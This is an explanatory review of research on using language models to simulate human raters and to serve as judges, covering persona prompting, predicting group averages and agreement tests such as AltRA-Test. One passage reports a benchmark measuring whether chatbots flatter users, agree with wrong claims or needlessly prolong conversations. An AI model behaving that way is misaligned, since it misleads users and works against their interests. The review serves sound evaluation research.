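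Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. They had four models answer as a described person, giving a short reason and then a rating, and compared the errors with a baseline of always guessing the dataset's mean. Llama 3.3 70B did better than the baseline on offensiveness (an average error of 0.78 points, against 0.82), toxicity and chatbot safety. It did worse on politeness and on conversations between doctors and patients, and the other three models did worse than the baseline in most cases. The errors were generally no larger for minority groups.

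These results do not show that the descriptions helped, because reading the text alone can let a model do better than always guessing the mean. A test of the descriptions would also need the same model's ratings without them.

The human ratings are also sparse. Each text in Occhipinti and colleagues' data had about six ratings, so a small group often had just one or two. A single rating puts the whole group at one point on the scale, so even a good prediction will look far from it. To check this, the researchers randomly kept one rating per group for each text and recalculated the gaps, repeating the draw 20 times. Most of the base models' bias toward White raters disappeared. The instruction-tuned models' bias shrank but remained in every model, so its direction is more certain than its size.

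This objection applies less to the harm from adding a description, because the scores with and without the description use the same human ratings. When the researchers resampled both the raters and the models, the 95% interval for the loss among Black raters ran from 0.020 to 0.048.

### Longer descriptions

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), models usually agreed most with human raters when the description included one to three characteristics, and never when it included all of them. The paper tested every combination of the five to nine characteristics recorded in each of five datasets, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

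On toxicity, Mistral 7B's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.276 without a description to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no description. Adding the rater's race to the prompt lowered Llama 3.2 3B's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the full description, because the best result is picked from 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but there is only one set of all eight characteristics. That cannot explain the whole decline, because there are 70 sets of four, and on toxicity none of them did better than the best smaller set. Other tasks had exceptions, including a model that did best on sentiment with five characteristics.

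The researchers could not predict which characteristics were useful from how strongly each one affected human ratings. They suggest that a characteristic is more useful when the groups within it respond to the same words in similar ways. This was true of race and LGBTQ status in the toxicity data, but not of gender in the sentiment data, where words that made a text more positive for men often did the opposite for women. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since some of the correlations rest on only five characteristics.

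### How well models reproduce a population's answers

Rating texts is one of many tasks on which researchers have tried to simulate groups. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and ratings of jokes. They asked 45 models to predict how a population's answers divide among the options. Their score compares a model's prediction with an even split:

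$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every option the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of probability in the wrong place. Suppose 70% of people choose the first of two options. An even split is off by 0.2. A model that predicts 80% is off by 0.1 and scores 50, while a model that predicts 100% is off by 0.3 and scores −50. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, so that questions with nearly even splits do not distort the score.)

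Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means an even split would have been a better prediction. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

Instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed but hurt on those where they were most divided. Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because a base model learns to give some probability to everything people might write, while later training rewards the single answer that people prefer. Rating tasks with much disagreement are therefore hard for the instruction-tuned models that developers normally use.

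Predictions also got worse when the prompt named a particular group. The five models the researchers examined dropped by an average of 1.3 to 4.6 points each. Naming a gender lowered the score by 1.2 points, and naming a level of religious practice lowered it by 9.9. The researchers had chosen questions on which groups differed most, so the drops would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Across eight of them, the score correlated strongly (0.94) with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that newer models may do better. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) generated silicon samples with GPT-5.4 in two ways, and both still differed meaningfully from the human samples.

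### Using a person's own ratings

Demographic groups often differ less from each other than the people within them do. The largest group difference in the table above, for Black raters on offensiveness, is about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. Even a model that reproduced this difference perfectly would predict little of the variation among Black raters.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on people's ratings. Some versions of the model were given only the text, while others were also given the rater's characteristics, an ID number, or both. When raters from the training data judged new texts, the characteristics improved the predictions slightly and the ID number improved them much more. Using both was barely better than using the ID number alone. For raters who weren't in the training data, neither helped.

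The small gain from including raters' characteristics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of them. The description identified each of these people individually, so the model could learn one person's rating habits without learning anything about the group.

A developer can also put a person's past ratings directly in the prompt. For *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained raters compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose the first, the second or neither. Each task had 21 raters, who made 100 judgments each. Afterwards, the raters watched a replay of their work and explained their choices aloud. The researchers also recorded clicks and reading times.

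The researchers set aside 60 of each person's judgments for testing and drew up to eight examples from the other 40. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and then, if so, which response they would choose. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier with different numbers and kinds of examples.

Across all these versions, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The version the researchers recommend gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with the person's spoken reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which were 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. Adding records of clicks and reading times usually made the predictions worse.

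Part of the gain was specific to the person. When the researchers replaced someone's examples with other people's, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But on average the method did not do significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent answer. Individual simulation would be most useful when a person disagrees with the majority, which happened in 20% to 23% of judgments. On those judgments the method was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers.

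Some people were much harder to predict than others, especially those who often chose neither response on the helpfulness task. The researchers did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect simulation could get.

A person's values may also be a useful guide. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues in which people's expressed values predicted their ratings better than demographic labels did. Both methods need information from each person, and spoken reasons take about five times as long to collect as records of clicks. These methods could help a developer get more ratings from people it has already recruited, but they can't replace the older women who never signed up.

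## Should the model play one rater or predict the group's average?

A developer who wants to know how women see a comment can ask a model for one of the many ratings women might give ("Rate this comment as a 40-year-old woman would") or for their average ("What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?"). Models usually predict the average better than they imitate individual raters. On a single comment, one predicted average can be about as accurate as a handful of real ratings.

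### One rating or the average

Suppose 30% of women find a comment toxic. If "toxic" counts as 1 and any other rating as 0, the group's average is 0.30. A persona rater that perfectly imitated randomly chosen women would say "toxic" 30% of the time, but any one answer would be a poor estimate of the average because it can only be 0 or 1. A model asked for the percentage can give 30% in a single answer.

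In practice, persona raters lack much of this variety. If a model answers "not toxic" for every simulated woman, the estimated share of women who would call the text toxic is 0%, however many women the developer simulates. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports the same clustering of answers when separate agents each play one member of a population, and recommends predicting the distribution first.

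Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters to estimate the share of people who would apply a label. They either asked the model for the percentage or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. Asking for the percentage came closer to the human share in 92.5% of 120 comparisons, and in 98% when the items divided people. Part of the gap arose because asking for the most likely label discouraged varied answers.

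The pattern is similar for survey questions. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, descriptions of real respondents and asked for either one answer or a probability for each answer. On US social attitudes, the pooled probabilities differed from the human distribution by 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, while single answers differed by 0.056 to 0.090. But none of the models predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group.

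### Prediction as estimation

People can also predict a group's average instead of giving their own opinion, a task researchers call perspective-taking. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models at this task, using 120 online comments from an earlier project by Duan and colleagues. About 55 women and 54 men had given their own rating of each comment on a five-level scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The study used the share of women or men who chose one of the two toxic levels as each group's true value. Amin and colleagues added ratings from non-binary people, but could recruit only enough people for about 15 ratings per comment.

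Other participants, who had not rated the comments, estimated what percentage of each group would find the comments toxic. The models answered the same question with the same definitions and were given none of the human ratings. They ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

The researchers split the mean squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

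$$\text{MSE}_k = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Here μ is the bias, V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the estimates' errors once the bias is removed. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The middle term is shared error, which limits a crowd of people as well as a panel of models.

The table applies the formula to a comment that 30% of the group finds toxic. The figures for bias, correlation and the variance of people's guesses are invented. The model's variance is about what Amin and colleagues measured for Gemma 3 12B.

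| Source of the estimates | Bias | Variance | Correlation | Error of one | Error of ten | Error of unlimited estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members' own ratings | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0 |
| People's guesses of the percentage | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| One model's predictions | +0.15 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0235 | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |

The real results followed this pattern. In the main comparison, which used GPT models, a single model prediction had a lower error than a single person's guess, whether the target group was women, men or non-binary people. People's guesses were usually too low, so averaging more of them reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off. For women's judgments, one model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. That is close to the number of ratings a toxicity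 project normally pays for. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that five ratings per comment gave the best balance of cost and accuracy.

People also did worse when guessing for a group they did not belong to, especially women guessing for men. Amin and colleagues suggest that guessers have a skewed picture of who is in the group and also judge the comment by their own standards, and that these two errors reinforce each other. If each error lowers the guess by 0.10, the guess is 0.20 too low and the squared error is 0.04, twice the 0.02 obtained by squaring each error separately and adding the results. The study did not measure the two errors separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

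### The break-even point

A developer can work out how many human ratings a prediction is worth on one item. If a share p of the group finds the item toxic, a random member's rating is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average squared distance from p is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

At 30%, this is 0.21. Averaging n independent ratings divides it by n, while a model that misses by b has a squared error of b². The two are equal when

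$$n^* = \frac{p(1-p)}{b^2}$$

If a model's prediction is off by 0.15, its squared error is 0.0225, so the break-even point is 0.21/0.0225, or about 9.3 ratings. The prediction has a lower squared error than an average of up to nine ratings (0.0233 for nine) but a higher one than an average of ten (0.021). The next table gives the break-even number for other cases.

| Share of the group that says "toxic" | Model misses by 5 points | By 10 points | By 15 points | By 20 points |
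|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 84 | 21 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 11.1 | 6.3 |

Predictions are worth the most on items that divide people, because one person's rating reveals little about the average on those items. By the formula, a prediction worth three to five ratings, as in Amin and colleagues' result, typically misses by 20 to 26 points on an item with a 30% share. Neither such a prediction nor an average of three to five ratings is very accurate.

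The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The share among 55 women only estimates the share among all women, and this sampling noise counts as model error. It doesn't count as error for the small samples of women, because the researchers drew those samples from the same 55.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same ratio to survey questions and current models. They divided the average variance of one respondent's answer by the model's mean squared error. Across 961 questions from older surveys, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 21. But a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, so the average is a poor guide to any one question.

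### Why more people help and more draws do not

Ratings from randomly chosen group members are unbiased estimates of the group's average, so a developer who needs an accurate figure for one item will do better with enough of these ratings than with a biased model.

A developer who wants an average over many items needs far fewer human ratings per item to exceed the model's accuracy than one who wants a score for each item, because the errors in single human ratings largely cancel across items and a consistent bias in the model does not. The break-even number for single items therefore does not show how many human ratings the model saves when the developer evaluates a whole chatbot.

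Asking the model again adds little because its answers barely vary. Bang and colleagues found that averaging two runs increased the number of respondents a model was equivalent to by only 1% to 3%. Combining all sixteen models, with weights chosen to suit the test questions, was equivalent to 25 respondents, while the best single model was equivalent to 23. Simulating sixteen separate personas did not consistently beat asking for the share directly. Amin and colleagues got modest gains from mixing model families, but the mixtures were often worse than the strongest single model.

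Changing the prompt can reduce the bias itself. Adding definitions of toxicity and its levels generally lowered the error of the GPT-OSS models, but adding three comments with their human percentages made GPT-5.1 worse.

### When reasoning makes predictions worse

Letting a model reason first can also increase the bias, which Amin and colleagues call the reasoning paradox. They read the reasoning that Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 models wrote before predicting non-binary people's ratings, and found that the models often shifted from estimating how people would react to deciding whether a comment met the definition of toxicity. For a comment that called all men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did.

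In these cases reasoning lowered the predictions, which improved accuracy only when they started too high. Non-binary people found the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B predicted 79%, so lowering its prediction improved it. Qwen3 32B predicted 61% and GPT-5.4 nano 59%, both already too low, so reasoning made them less accurate.

The cause may be how developers train reasoning models. Ni and colleagues compared ordinary models with models built on the same base but trained to reason using problems with checkable answers. On items that divided people, the reasoning models did worse in 82% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. In a small sample of cases, the reasoning models mostly predicted as if everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models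 took more account of people's different backgrounds.

Other evidence on reasoning is more favourable. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on language-inference questions that 100 people had answered. Reasoning brought the models' probabilities closer to the human shares in nearly every case, but it mainly affected which answer ranked first and had much less influence on how the models divided the remaining probability. A Pew Research Center study cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings. To find out whether reasoning helps, a developer would have to compare predictions with and without it on items that the group has already rated.

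### Rare and narrowly defined groups

The 120 comments cover only gender, so Amin and colleagues also used DICES-350, the chatbot conversations from Aroyo and colleagues' safety project. They asked models what percentage of a demographic group would find the chatbot's final reply unsafe. The models' errors were generally larger for less common groups. For example, they were larger for Black raters than for White raters. For all 16 models, error also rose as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women.

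Narrow groups also have fewer raters, so noise in the human average may explain part of the increase in error. It cannot explain all of it, because for several models the error fell as the group narrowed from Generation Z to Generation Z men with at most a high-school education. A narrow group may be easier to predict if its members agree more or if the training text covers it well.

A model can have a low error without capturing how a group differs from others. If women and men rate most comments alike, for example, a model can do well by predicting the same percentage for both. Amin and colleagues therefore checked whether predicted differences between groups correlated with the real differences across comments. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 when people guessed for their own group and 0.34 for the best model, a difference that was not statistically significant. For men and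 non-binary people, it was 0.31 when people guessed for their own group, but only 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning.

### Why persona prompting looks so much worse

Persona studies set a harder target, usually testing whether a model reproduces individual ratings or the full spread of a group's ratings. A model can predict the average correctly and still fail at both. Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether naming a group improves the match, whereas Amin and colleagues tested whether a prediction for a named group is more accurate than a few human ratings. A model can pass Amin and colleagues' test with a good guess about people in general.

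The result for all respondents is a fairly good estimate for a broad group. In US polls, Bang and colleagues found that using it to estimate the result for men or for women was as accurate as surveying 179 people from that group. The best model's prediction was as accurate as surveying 34.

The two studies also tested different models. Occhipinti and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters, and in Amin and colleagues' tests, whether a model beat a human guesser could depend on which model was used. Results also vary by rater group, and the studies partly agree on how, since both found that models did worse on Black raters than on White raters.

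Persona answers can also get the differences between groups wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), they matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons between groups and reversed it in 51. They missed groups' real shares by 29 points on average.

Newer models can predict a group's answers much better when they are given the real result for the whole population. In Bang and colleagues' tests across twenty demographic and political groups, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 27 members of the group. Adding the population result to the prompt raised that number to 163. The population result alone was only as informative as 15 respondents, so the model supplied useful information about how the groups differed, at least on US polls taken around an election.

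### Accuracy and having a say

Even a perfect prediction of women's average rating would not give women a say in the evaluation. The prediction covers only the question the developer chose, while a woman who reads a chatbot's reply can object to the definition of harm, point out a problem the developer never listed, or refuse to reduce her view to a number.

Amin and colleagues accept this objection for high-stakes decisions, where they say direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy. They propose using models for routine averages and spending the money saved on people where context or legitimacy matters. Three to five paid ratings per comment also give a group little say, so the proposal could increase participation if developers spend the savings that way. The researchers also recommend regular human audits, because a model can return nearly the same wrong percentage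 every time.

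## How is agreement with human raters measured and tested?

Developers measure how well a judge agrees with people by having both rate the same items, calculating an agreement coefficient, and comparing it with the agreement between two people. Two recent tests use that comparison to decide, yes or no, whether the judge could replace a human rater. A judge can do well on all of these measures even if its average rating is far too high or too low.

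### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that the judge and a person rate the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because one rating is much more common than the others. If people accept 90 of 100 outputs, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time but never catches a bad output.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

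$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same number of each rating but assigned them to outputs at random. People accept 90% of the outputs and the judge accepts 100%, so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.

Another judge might accept 84 of the 90 acceptable outputs and reject 6 of the 10 unacceptable ones, so it also agrees with people 90% of the time. But it accepts 88 outputs in all, so $p_e$ is 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.804, and its kappa is 0.49. Percent agreement doesn't distinguish this judge from the one that accepts everything.

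Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements on an ordered scale. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5, because the gap is four times as wide.

### Krippendorff's alpha and correlation

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, but many projects have dozens, each of whom rates only some of the items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

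$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. If two ratings of the same reply differ 24% of the time and two randomly drawn ratings differ 40% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.24/0.40 = 0.40. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

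Correlation suits numerical scores, but a constant gap between the judge's scores and people's doesn't affect it. The gap does show up in the mean absolute error, the average distance between two raters' scores.

The same ratings can look better on one coefficient than on another. In *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), three legal experts scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. Pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.70, weighted kappa of 0.49 and mean absolute error of 1.95 points. A developer who expected a kappa near 1 would think a judge with 0.49 was mediocre, but by that measure the judge would agree with these experts as well as they agreed with each other.

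### Equal agreement, different averages

None of these coefficients measures whether the judge's errors cancel out. The table shows three hypothetical judges that each rate 100 outputs, 70 of which people accept.

| Judge | Acceptable outputs it accepts (of 70) | Unacceptable outputs it rejects (of 30) | Agreement | Kappa | Share it reports as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 | 70% |
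| Too lenient | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.41 | 90% |
| Too strict | 50 | 30 | 80% | 0.60 | 50% |

All three judges agree with people on 80 outputs, but only the one with balanced errors reports the right share. Kappa is highest for the strict judge, whose estimate is 20 points too low, so it does not solve the problem. The developer has to measure the two kinds of error separately, as sensitivity and specificity do.

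It also helps to know which features of an output go with the errors. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the judge's underlying score as

$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

where $X$ lists features such as length or tone and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each one on the judge once people's own preferences are taken into account. A developer can then test whether a feature shifts the judge's ratings away from people's. The researchers point out that people have biases too. If people also prefer longer answers, removing the judge's preference for length could make agreement worse.

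### Human agreement as the yardstick

People disagree with one another, so a judge cannot agree perfectly with all of them. Researchers usually calculate the same coefficient for pairs of people and compare the judge's agreement with people against it.

A typical recent example is *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage harmful intimacy, dependence or needlessly long conversations. It uses Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular rule, such as the one against unsolicited flattery. To check the judge, six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), while two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

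The confidence interval for the human figure, based on 90 replies, extends about 6.5 percentage points in either direction. That is precise enough to rule out a poor judge, but not to show that the judge is exactly as good as a person. The raters also belonged to the group that wrote the rules, and people outside the group might interpret the rules differently.

Pooling all the rules hid lower agreement on some of them. In a second study, Huang and colleagues collected two human labels for each of 180 replies, with 20 replies for each of nine rules. The table gives percent agreement, with kappa in brackets.

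| Behaviour the rule prohibits | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal details | 95.0% (0.90) | 97.5% (0.95) |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% (0.68) | 92.5% (0.84) |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0% (0.90) | 82.5% (0.66) |
| Going along with wrong claims | 80.0% (0.57) | 70.0% (0.42) |
| Flattery | 90.0% (0.76) | 70.0% (0.44) |
| All nine rules | 86.7% (0.73) | 82.2% (0.65) |

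Each rule has only 20 replies, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap on flattery is wide. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did even worse on that rule, each agreeing with people 65% of the time. Deciding whether praise is excessive seems hard for all three judges, though not for people.

The three judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order when they scored the same replies, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between any two judges. But their estimates of how often a chatbot broke the rules differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. A developer could use any of these judges to rank systems, but would need human ratings to choose between their estimates of how often a system breaks the rules.

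### Consistent judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows why it isn't enough to check a judge by running it several times, as some developers do. Nine people and two small judge models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama was more consistent but also less accurate, scoring answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen. The two models' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than with people's, so agreement between the models would also have been a misleading sign of agreement with people.

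Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters' scores was 0.967. However, the test was small, its judges are much weaker than current models, and all the answers came from GPT-2, a model from 2019. The test shows that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with human raters, but not how often this happens with newer judges.

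### When several ratings are defensible

So far, each human rating has counted as that person's whole opinion. But a rater who has to answer yes or no may think that either answer is reasonable. A joke might be toxic in one setting and harmless in another, or the instructions might not say how much rudeness is too much. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this rating indeterminacy. (Guerdan also led the work on doubly robust estimation.)

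A forced choice makes the rater pick one answer, while a response set lets the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable. The next table gives an invented example with two comments.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" when forced | Include "toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
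| Comment B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The example assumes that, for comment A, a quarter of the raters who accept both answers choose "toxic" when they have to pick one. The two comments then get the same split of forced choices, although 70% of raters accept "toxic" as a description of comment A and only 40% accept it for comment B. A developer who wants to remove comments that at least half of raters accept as toxic should therefore remove comment A and keep comment B.

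Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with a formula:

$$O = F(E\theta)$$

$\theta$ contains the share of raters who hold each response set, $E$ describes their mistakes, and $F$ describes how they choose one answer from a set. If raters make no mistakes, the share of forced choices that are "toxic" for comment A is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.4. The researchers prove that, even without mistakes, nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices unless the scale has a separate option for every response set.

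Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. If a judge interprets comment A exactly as people do but chooses "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable, the developer counts an error because most people chose "not toxic". A judge that interprets the comments less accurately could look better because it chooses the same answer as most people in doubtful cases. In simulations, agreement with the majority label was an unreliable way to choose a judge when people and judges favored opposite answers in such cases.

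The researchers recommend giving raters and judges an option for every case, such as "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, or letting them select every answer they consider reasonable (a response set). The developer then compares the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's probability of accepting it. If only forced choices are available, the developer should compare the full distributions of ratings instead of the majority labels. In the simulations, one rating per item on a scale with an option for every case was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices per item on an incomplete scale.

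Guerdan and colleagues also tested five judges on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, all much weaker than the models of late 2026. The researchers measured how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to remove a comment. Raters had been required to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

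When the researchers assumed that 30% of these people would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on agreement with the majority label, but it made the same decision as people on only 55% of comments. The best judge, Mistral Small, did so on 84%. When they assumed that none would have accepted it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scored highest on majority agreement and was the best judge, making the same decision as people on 61% of comments. Mistral Small scored highest on the measure that compared response sets, but did so on only 6%.

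Both measures can therefore mislead a developer who doesn't know roughly how many raters would accept both answers. Before choosing a judge model, the developer could estimate this by asking a few people to select every answer they consider acceptable.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Even with a good coefficient, a developer has to decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a statistical test that compares the judge with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

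Suppose three doctors rate the same 100 replies from the health chatbot. The developer sets aside the first doctor's ratings and checks, for each reply, whether the judge's rating or that doctor's is closer to the other two doctors' ratings. For categorical ratings, closeness is the share of the other two doctors who gave the same rating. For numerical scores, it depends on the distance from the other two doctors' scores.

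The judge might be closer on 15 replies and the first doctor on 20, with ties on the other 65. Ties count in favour of both. The judge is therefore at least as close as the doctor on 80% of replies, and the doctor is at least as close as the judge on 85%. The test looks for evidence that

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{doctor}} - \varepsilon$$

where the two values of $\rho$ are these shares and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that allows the judge to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

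The doctor's lead is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.059. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is (0.05 − 0.20)/0.059, or about −2.5. A value this low would be unlikely if the judge were really worse by the full margin, so the judge counts as beating the doctor. With a margin of 0.1, the statistic is only −0.8, and the judge does not win. A win therefore doesn't mean that the judge is better, since the doctor was closer more often in this example.

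The developer repeats the comparison for the other two doctors and applies a correction, because each additional test gives the judge another chance to win by luck. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three doctors.

Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 experiment, but the version tested had only 120 comparisons, with about two ratings each. A judge fails when the evidence in its favour is too weak, so a failure on so little data does not prove that it is worse than a person.

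Fan and colleagues used the test for their law exams, with a margin of zero. Their judge took the lowest of the scores given by GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. They compared the judge with each expert by how close each came to the average of the other two experts' scores. Of the 50 answers, the judge was closer than the first expert on 36, the second on 34 and the third on 37. It beat all three even after the correction. The researchers also tried other models and combinations, and choosing from several candidates makes it easier to find one that passes by luck.

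A judge does better on the test by being close to the consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge always gives the majority rating or, for numerical scores, the average. Each expert's personal habits move their scores away from the average, so a judge could beat all three experts without being able to predict how any one of them would rate an answer.

### AltRA-Test and mixed panels

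The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each rating, and each rater has to rate many of the same items. Crowdworkers often rate only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who they were. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), co-written by all three creators of the earlier test, found that 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet that test's requirements.

Their new test, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human ratings for each item but no information about the raters. Instead of comparing the judge with one person, it checks whether a panel of raters still agrees after the judge replaces one of them. The steps are:

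1. Draw a random sample of items, putting each one back after drawing it so that it can appear again. This imitates collecting a new set of items.
2. Pick three human ratings for each item. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three, chosen at random, with the judge's rating. This gives the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels.
5. Subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's and add a margin.
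6. Repeat the process 300 times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

For panels of three, the default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement:

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

If the human panel has an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.34. If the human panel's alpha is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The formula also gives a smaller margin for larger panels, because replacing one rating out of ten changes alpha less than replacing one out of three.

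Omar and colleagues chose the default margin using simulations in which they knew the correct rating of every item. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the simulated judges that made fewer errors than people and less than 5% of those that made more. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the better judges. When both tests wrongly accepted judges at the same rate, it accepted more of the better judges than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

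One real dataset, of images with known labels, allowed a similar check. People labelled the images correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### How often judges pass

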